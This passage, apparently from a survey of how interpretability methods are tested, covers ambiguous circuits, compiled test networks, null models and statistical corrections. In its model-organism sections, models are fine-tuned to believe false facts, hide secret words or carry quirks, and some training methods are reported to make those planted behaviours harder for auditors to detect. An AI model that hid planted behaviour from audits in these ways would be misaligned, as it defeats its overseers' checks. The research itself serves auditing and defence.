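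As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

These searches assume that an explanation is valid if it passes the usual tests perfectly, and that units can be read as logic gates. They don't show that all the explanations differ in an interesting way, since a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. The finding that two different algorithms both passed is harder to dismiss. The searches also don't show that large language models are equally ambiguous. The biggest network in the study, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but the rest of the network was too large to search. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects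 the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Yavuz provides some evidence from real language models. One question was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer, "Scar", depends on first working out "Simba". Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba", which usually made "Simba" the model's preferred answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions. Among the questions where replacing the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

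Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs checking. The ambiguity extends beyond toy networks but isn't universal, at least within the groups of 12.

### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

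Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher needs a map that links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They take a variable's value from one input and insert it while processing another, in both the network and the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree. Most researchers use linear maps, and so assume that the network stores each variable along fixed directions.

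Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
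- every output can be produced by some setting of each layer;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

If every input produces distinct activations, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and supplies whatever value the algorithm needs. In practice, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on a version of the Mary-and-John task even when the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

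The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could find it from limited data or that a map learned from examples would work on new ones. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the learned map scored badly. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear maps, whose scores followed the model's own ability more closely as training progressed. A high score can still be informative, but only alongside an assumption about how the network stores information. Testing on new names is an easy way to detect a map that has memorised its examples.

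### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that seem desirable. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds together a separate function of each input, each input gets the score that its function would get alone. Two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties.

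The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed somewhat from its current value. The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for making the decision:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of not reporting it when it is absent. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and the user can't be sure of doing better than that.

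In a model with one input, completeness forces the attribution score to equal f(x) − f(baseline). Let the baseline be 0 and the current input be 1. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between these points, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The input scores 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

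The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include sufficiently varied piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The bound describes the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments.

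Despite the theorem, the plain gradient is reliable for questions about small enough changes, and most attribution methods are correct for linear models. Users can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would show whether a model depends on any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, if the model's output can't change too steeply. This works because the user has first defined what counts as dependence.

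*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can be both faithful and stable. The result depends on there being equally good models that rank the features differently, so it mainly concerns explanations meant to hold after retraining.

### Useful explanations and scientific standards

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful for a stated purpose. This view has gained ground as AI laboratories have turned towards practical goals. Méloux and colleagues take it seriously, and note that defenders of one causal abstraction method made this argument. Critics had argued that interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the model.

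The reply works for some purposes. In the min(1, a + b) example, someone who only wants to predict the output on ordinary inputs can use either one-part circuit. Neither circuit is enough for switching the behaviour off, because removing one part leaves the other to produce the same output. A useful explanation therefore has to be right about whatever its purpose depends on. *Dead Salmons* is sympathetic to the pragmatic view but adds that tests of usefulness need baselines and error bars too.

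Lee and colleagues set a higher bar for anyone who wants to use interpretations to evaluate models. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated runs find the same mechanism and small disturbances don't change the answer. It should also be predictive, with consequences for conditions that nobody has yet tested. They rate four families of method:

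| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are trained to reach their answers through concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. "Attention" here means explanations based on how strongly a model's attention heads connect different words. No family meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

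These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they depend heavily on the particular claim. For example, "A linear probe can read sentiment from layer 6 of this model with 90% accuracy on new film reviews" is falsifiable and makes a prediction. The same probe might be offered as evidence that "Layer 6 understands sentiment", but that claim is not falsifiable and makes no prediction.

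## Building test networks whose workings are known

Researchers who don't know how a network works can test an interpretation method on another network, built so that its workings are known. Some of these test networks are tiny, with weights set by hand. Others are full language models with one deliberately added behavior. The more completely a test network's workings are known, the less it usually resembles an ordinarily trained network, so a method that scores well on it may not do as well on a real one.

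### Networks written by hand

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of attention heads and MLPs behind GPT-2 and most later language models. The compiler sets these weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on each token separately become MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions of the residual stream.

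One of the example programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "x a c x", the correct values are:

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP: is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer: fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

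The network's first attention layer and second MLP do nothing, so a correct circuit contains only the first MLP and the second attention layer. A probe can also be misleading on this network. The network's input already includes the identity of each token, so a probe can pick out the "x" tokens before the first MLP has run. This doesn't mean the network has already computed the marks, because the program computes them in the first MLP.

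Compiled networks are unusually easy to read because each variable lines up with its own dimensions. They also can't express some of what language models do, such as making a word slightly more likely because of an earlier word. Lindner and colleagues therefore call a good result on them "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A bad result is also inconclusive, since a method might depend on a property of trained networks that compiled ones lack.

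*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small hand-built networks for testing feature attribution. Most isolate a single behaviour, as a unit test checks one function in a program. In one network, some inputs cancel the effect of others, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a patient's normal temperature less reassuring. Another has an input that adds the same amount to the score of every class. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 1, which the network converts into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. If the extra input adds 3 to both, the scores become 5 and 4, but the probabilities stay the same. The input's correct importance for the probabilities is therefore zero. A method applied to the scores would find that the input matters, because it does change the scores.

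Each hand-built network comes with matching synthetic data. A network trained on that data might reach high accuracy by a different rule from the one that generated the labels. If an attribution method then disagreed with the rule, the disagreement could come from either the method or the network. With a hand-built network, it must come from the method, its software or the answer key. The benchmark revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

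Knowing exactly how a network works doesn't always determine its attribution scores. XAI-Units includes networks that compute OR, which is true if at least one input is true. This is essentially the min(1, a + b) example, so any answer key depends on a convention for sharing credit between the inputs. Evaluators should check that convention before counting a different score as a mistake.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

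Compressing a compiled network can make it more realistic by forcing its variables to share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues did this by training a projection into a smaller residual stream while leaving the other weights fixed. The program that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A sorting program also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. Their average cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was only about 0.8. The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked, and nobody would have noticed this from the network's accuracy.

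In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a transformer to match a known circuit. They first assign each step of the circuit to a component of the untrained transformer. During training, they overwrite activations with values from another input, as in tests of causal abstraction, and penalise any difference between the network's output and the circuit's.

An earlier version of this technique stopped there, and the components with no assigned step often ended up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues overwrite those components too, and penalise any change in the answer. The training loss has three parts:

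L = L(task) + L(match) + w × L(strict)

The first part penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes, the second penalises disagreement with the circuit, and the third penalises any influence from unassigned components. The weight w ranges from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Most follow circuits from Tracr programs, but one follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit and has six layers with four heads each. On the apple sentence, its first step finds where the repeated name first appeared. The second step passes "John" on as the name to suppress, and the third raises the score of every other name, which leaves "Mary" as the answer. A correct explanation includes exactly the layers assigned to these steps. Each step is assigned to a whole layer, so this network can't be used to test whether a method finds the right head within a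 layer.

The weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's do, since most of Tracr's are zero. The benchmark also distinguished between circuit-finding methods that earlier comparisons could not tell apart. But an unassigned component can still add a constant amount to the output, because overwriting it with its value from another input changes nothing. Replacing such components with their averages had no effect either, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. Yavuz's capital-city experiment illustrates the problem, because setting activations to zero there removed a constant signal.

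Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. This is probably true of many methods, but the networks have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they matched their circuits perfectly. A method that relies on gradients could fail for that reason alone. Each network also performs only one task, so it has too few features to be a useful test of sparse autoencoders, which researchers often test on synthetic activations.

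### Synthetic data with removable parts

Another approach is to control the data and train the network in the ordinary way. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A classifier learns to recognise them from 50,000 computer-generated pictures. The researchers can then redraw any picture without one of the parts, and measure the part's importance by how far the score for the correct species falls:

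importance of a part = f(whole bird) − f(bird without the part)

Suppose the score is 10 for the whole bird, 4 without the beak and 9 without the tail. The beak's importance is 6 and the tail's is 1, so a correct explanation gives the beak a much higher total than the tail.

A classifier trained only on whole birds might react to a missing beak simply because it had never seen a bird without one. The training set therefore includes birds with missing parts, and any species that the remaining parts could belong to counts as a correct answer. Most tests that blank out pixels in ordinary photographs lack this safeguard.

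The answer key still comes from removing one part at a time, so it can understate the importance of redundant parts, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part separately. As a further check, they work out which sets of parts are enough to identify each species. An accurate classifier must use at least one of those sets, so a complete explanation should cover at least one too.

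*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. Its answer key consists of the features that influence the trained network, rather than those that determine the correct label, so the key remains valid when a network has learned the wrong rule. This matters for the paper's time-series classifier, which was not very accurate.

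Their table has three inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

An input's importance is how much the network's output falls when that input goes down by one step. If all three inputs are equal and the output closely follows the left-hand side, the importances should be roughly in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and a correct explanation would give the same ratio.

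The plain gradient scored highest in this table, with a similarity to the answer key of 0.98 out of 1, while the next best method scored 0.78. But the effect of a step as small as 0.01 is almost the gradient by definition, so the test strongly favoured that method. A key based on setting each input to zero would have measured a different effect, and another method might have scored highest.

### Planting a behaviour in a language model

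Nobody can write out the full circuit of a modern language model, so researchers plant a known behaviour in a model and check whether an interpretation method can find it. Models altered in this way are called model organisms. Researchers usually make them by fine-tuning a finished chat model, which means continuing its training on a small new dataset. The dataset might consist of conversations in which the model shows the behaviour, or synthetic documents that present a falsehood as fact, such as articles that give the baking temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of the correct 350°F. Another technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to favour one response in each pair.

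For a model organism, the correct answer is a description of the behaviour. For the cake model, "it has learned unusual baking advice" would earn partial credit, and a full answer would also identify specific false facts the model learned, such as the wrong oven temperature. Model organisms are useful for testing whether a method can uncover something hidden, including in auditing games, where teams compete to find it. We can't use them to test a claim about which components produce the behaviour.

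Fine-tuning can also make the behaviour too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 organisms built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (weights). Twenty were trained to treat false facts as true, six were trained on harmful material such as bad medical advice, six were trained to hide a secret word, and one acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens.

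That average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added a multiple of it to the cake model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began explaining how to bake a cake. They also gave such results to an AI agent, which could send five prompts to each organism and to the model before fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

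Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. The model organisms then did worse on their fine-tuning data, as expected if the constant signal had been helping them fit it. Two of the three tested also did better on unrelated text, and the third did slightly worse.

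Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. When the data contained equal amounts of each, the agent no longer identified the topic reliably. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A method that uses these traces to find a planted behaviour might miss one that a model learned during broader training.

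### The same quirk trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. The quirks were a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

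Each quirk was trained in seven ways. Six started with a finished model and used conversations, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk in under 2.5% of the examples. This is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behavior by accident, and it was possible because OLMo's developers had published their training data. Repeat runs with the data in a different order, and submarine models trained on different data, brought the total to 61 models.

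A further 96 models learned the quirks by distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's responses. The teachers were the fine-tuned models and ordinary models instructed to show the quirk. OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa, because a teacher can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data when it shares a base model with the student.

A quirk might be easier to find simply because it appears more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to make each version of a quirk appear about equally often in answers to relevant prompts. Almost all the rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version's, though those for the OLMo models trained on synthetic documents about cakes were slightly further away. The quirks rarely appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers also checked whether another language model could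 guess the quirk from ordinary answers. It often could for the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers left these out of the main results, along with the Gemma equivalents and the students of both.

They then tried four interpretation methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the average activation difference to the model's activations as it writes.
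- The logit lens converts an activation vector directly into scores for tokens.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information.

In the main tests, all four compared the organism with an earlier version of the model. If the organism's quirk were favouring Italian dishes, the oracle would describe activation differences between the two versions on unrelated prompts, and another language model would try to guess the quirk from those descriptions.

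The same quirk could be easy or hard to read. This table covers the OLMo submarine models. The last column gives the average probability the logit lens assigned to quirk-related tokens, in the best of three layers.

| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Logit lens probability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| DPO on a finished model, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.10 |
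| DPO on a finished model, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Conversations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The integrated model mentioned submarines most often, but its quirk was the hardest to read. Integrated training also gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for nearly every quirk and base model. It did not always make quirks harder to find, as the logit lens result for Italian food showed.

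Distillation had an even larger effect. Oracles led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time for the fine-tuned models but only 16.3% for their students. The rate was lowest for students of DPO-trained teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 28.9% for students of teachers trained on conversations. One possible reason is that fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model. Students would lack this trace because they learn the quirk from a teacher's ordinary answers.

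Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because mixing had weakened the false beliefs in the earlier study, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirks constant. Duplicates also made up about 36% of one dataset they used for mixing, which may have contributed.

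Changing the base model or the source of the training data sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable quirks. Changing the order of the data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk. Both base models are small and the quirks are harmless, so a larger model with a dangerous quirk might give different results.

A quirk can be harder to interpret without being more realistic. Integrated training has a good claim to realism because it repeats a real stage of model development. Distillation is realistic only for models that learn from another model's answers, and is otherwise mainly an easy way to make a harder test. It would be most useful to compare these quirks with habits that arose by accident, but there are no known correct answers for checking interpretations of those habits.

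### Making test networks more realistic

Researchers can give up some of the answer key in exchange for realism. Tracr specifies every step of a very simple network. InterpBench has more natural weights but guarantees only which components do the work, and a model organism is a real language model with a key that may be one sentence long. A comparison that uses more than one kind of network can show whether a method fails only when the network becomes more realistic, though the change of task may also contribute. Several practical choices can help:

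- For compiled networks, rotate the activations so that each variable no longer has its own dimensions, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. After compressing a network, check its layers as well as its answers.
- When training a network to follow a circuit, test the components outside the circuit too, using a kind of ablation that played no part in training.
- If a test removes parts of the input, include examples with missing parts in the training data.
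- Mix as much unrelated data into a model organism's training as the quirk can survive, then measure whether this made the quirk harder to read.
- Plant each quirk in several ways and in more than one base model. Include students of DPO-trained teachers and, where the original training data is public, integrated training.
- Match how often each version shows its quirk, and report the rates. Also check whether someone could guess the quirk from ordinary answers.
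- Give the method an earlier version of the model only if it would have one in real use. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results with this comparison, but many real audits have no suitable earlier model.

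## Controls, random baselines and error bars

Evaluators can test whether a method detects a known mechanism by running it on networks where they have planted one. They also need to know how often the method reports a mechanism that isn't there, which they can measure by running the whole analysis on a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

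The dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) was a null model in this sense. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels (small volumes of the brain scan) for a response to the photographs. Sixteen passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.) About eight should pass by luck, and the software had also blurred neighbouring voxels together, which makes false positives clump. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

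*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recreates the mistake with the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then found the principal components of these averages (the directions in which the averages vary most) and tested each one for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive such a correction.

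A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Even random weights give each word its own vector, so their average still contains some information about which words appeared. A probe can use this to learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose a researcher tests 10 components in each of 13 layers (BERT's 12 layers plus the word vectors that feed into them), for a total of 130 tests. If none of the components is related to sentiment, 130 × 0.05 = 6.5 should still pass at the 0.05 level on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹³⁰, or about 99.9%.

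The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/130, or about 0.0004. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it can miss weak but real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/130, so the tenth smallest only has to be below about 0.004. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls this expected share for the features of a sparse autoencoder, and gives the example of 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10%, of which up to 13 would be false on average.

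The same problem arises when a researcher scans many components and presents only the best one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting both the uncorrected estimate and a Bonferroni-corrected interval, so readers can see how much the selection matters.

### How much of a score comes from training

A second illustration concerns effect size. Suppose a probe scores 80% on the trained network and 70% on a random one, and guessing would score 50%. The share of the apparent success that the random network also achieves is:

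(70 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 2/3

Two thirds of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from something other than training, such as the words themselves. If each score comes from a separate set of 300 sentences, the 95% interval for the remaining 10-point difference runs from about 3 to 17 points. Testing both networks on the same sentences usually narrows the interval, because some sentences are hard for both.

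*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for interpretable features in three language models and in copies with random weights, using a score on which chance is 0.5. The trained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 and its random copy scored 0.608, so the random copy achieved 36% of the trained model's improvement over chance. The share was 52% for Mistral 7B. The control used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much random copies differ from one another.

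*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deals with that variation by using many null models and calculating:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For 20 null models this is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for one test at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction for 130 tests would require at least 2,599 null models. Comparing the trained network's best score across all 130 tests with each random network's best score requires less computation, and it is fair because each network has the same number of chances to score well by chance.

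The paper applied the formula to probes on BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information without beating the random networks, because much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after a pass through random layers.

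A third experiment probed the language model Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places, given their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end, so training had added some spatial information, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

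### Choosing a null model

Different null models rule out different explanations for a result:

| Null model | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight randomisation | Every weight | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Reinitialised blocks | The weights of chosen layers | Do these layers add to what the rest of the network supplies? |
| Rotated representations | The axes of the activation space, but no distances or angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
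| Early checkpoints | The stage of training | Was the pattern there before the network learned the behaviour? |
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which input | Would the same procedure find a pattern in meaningless labels? |
| Random circuits | Which components are in the circuit | Is this circuit better than an arbitrary one of its size? |

The Pythia experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomly reinitialised only the blocks above them. Evaluating sparse autoencoders requires another baseline, in which part of the autoencoder stays frozen at random values.

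A null model can be uninformative for a particular method. Rotating the activations doesn't change an ordinary linear probe's score, because the probe can learn weights with the same rotation. Other null models are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve physics equations, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid of test points destroys its smoothness, so every concept easily passed this test. The researchers instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and repeated the full analysis on each, including training a new sparse autoencoder. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of these null scores.

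It often makes sense to use more than one null model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its answers, and compares it with two others. The first comes from fitting the same procedure to shuffled labels, which shows what the procedure can produce without real labels. The second is a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations, which shows whether any typical direction would have a similar effect. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) covers 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, and counts the choice of null model among its most consequential decisions. Its strictest check requires a result to beat the 95th percentile of every null model.

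### Weight randomisation and saliency maps

Random networks became a common control in interpretability after Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used them to test feature attribution methods for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that a method marks as important. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and checked whether the maps changed.

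Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from the plain gradient but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU. The guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

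Later critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the network but disputed what the test shows. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that if a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem, such as pictures that pair an espresso with a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test.

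Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure random noise can also pass, with excellent scores, because no two of them look alike. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images to see which affected the output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. The test can still detect a method that gives the same map whatever the weights are, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

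### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, brought formal tests to circuits. Three of the tests set a high standard:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
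- Minimality: each connection in the circuit should matter more than at least 90% of connections added at random. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

They tried these on two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
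| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes when the test finds no clear fault, so a small sample makes passing easier. The researchers did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass. The failures are therefore more informative than the passes. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

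Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The Mary-and-John circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its faithfulness wasn't due to chance. Tests that removed circuits were harder to interpret. With one common kind of ablation, removing the whole model did less damage on the Mary-and-John task than removing the circuit alone, which suggests that the damage from removing a circuit is a poor measure by itself.

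### How much circuits vary

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 10 connections each, 5 of them shared, score 5/15, or 0.33. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples, which are new datasets drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. Across three tasks and three models, the average Jaccard index was 0.56.

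Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit more. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the method ablated connections and combined their scores turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10, and the two shared only three connections. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that even the order in which one algorithm visits the attention heads within a layer can change the circuit substantially.

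Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Fewer than half produced a circuit that met the study's thresholds, and the median pair of those circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and main location. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. The choice of evaluation metric had the largest effect on how often the statements disagreed, while the random seed, which only selected the prompts, had almost no effect. Repeating an analysis with new seeds can therefore make it look much more reliable than it is.

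Mahale's random baseline shows why size matters in a null model. With all sizes pooled, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed in 73% of pairs, compared with 68% for random circuits, which makes the discovered ones look worse. But very large random circuits touch every component and always produce the same statement, which lowers the random rate. Among circuits of equal size, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

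Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1 across three seeds, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 seeds for image classifiers. A stable result isn't necessarily correct, though. Guided backpropagation's maps were stable even when the network's weights were random.

Low overlap between circuits does not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using inputs made of common or rare words. The circuits differed, but connections found for one kind of input generally helped on the others. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests found the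 difference in six networks that used different components for the two rules. A study that reports finding nothing needs a positive control like this as much as other studies need a null model.

### What a results table should state

A results table should let readers separate the effect of training from chance, selection and the researcher's settings. This example uses invented numbers for a sentiment probe:

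| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 80% in the best layer, on 300 unseen reviews |
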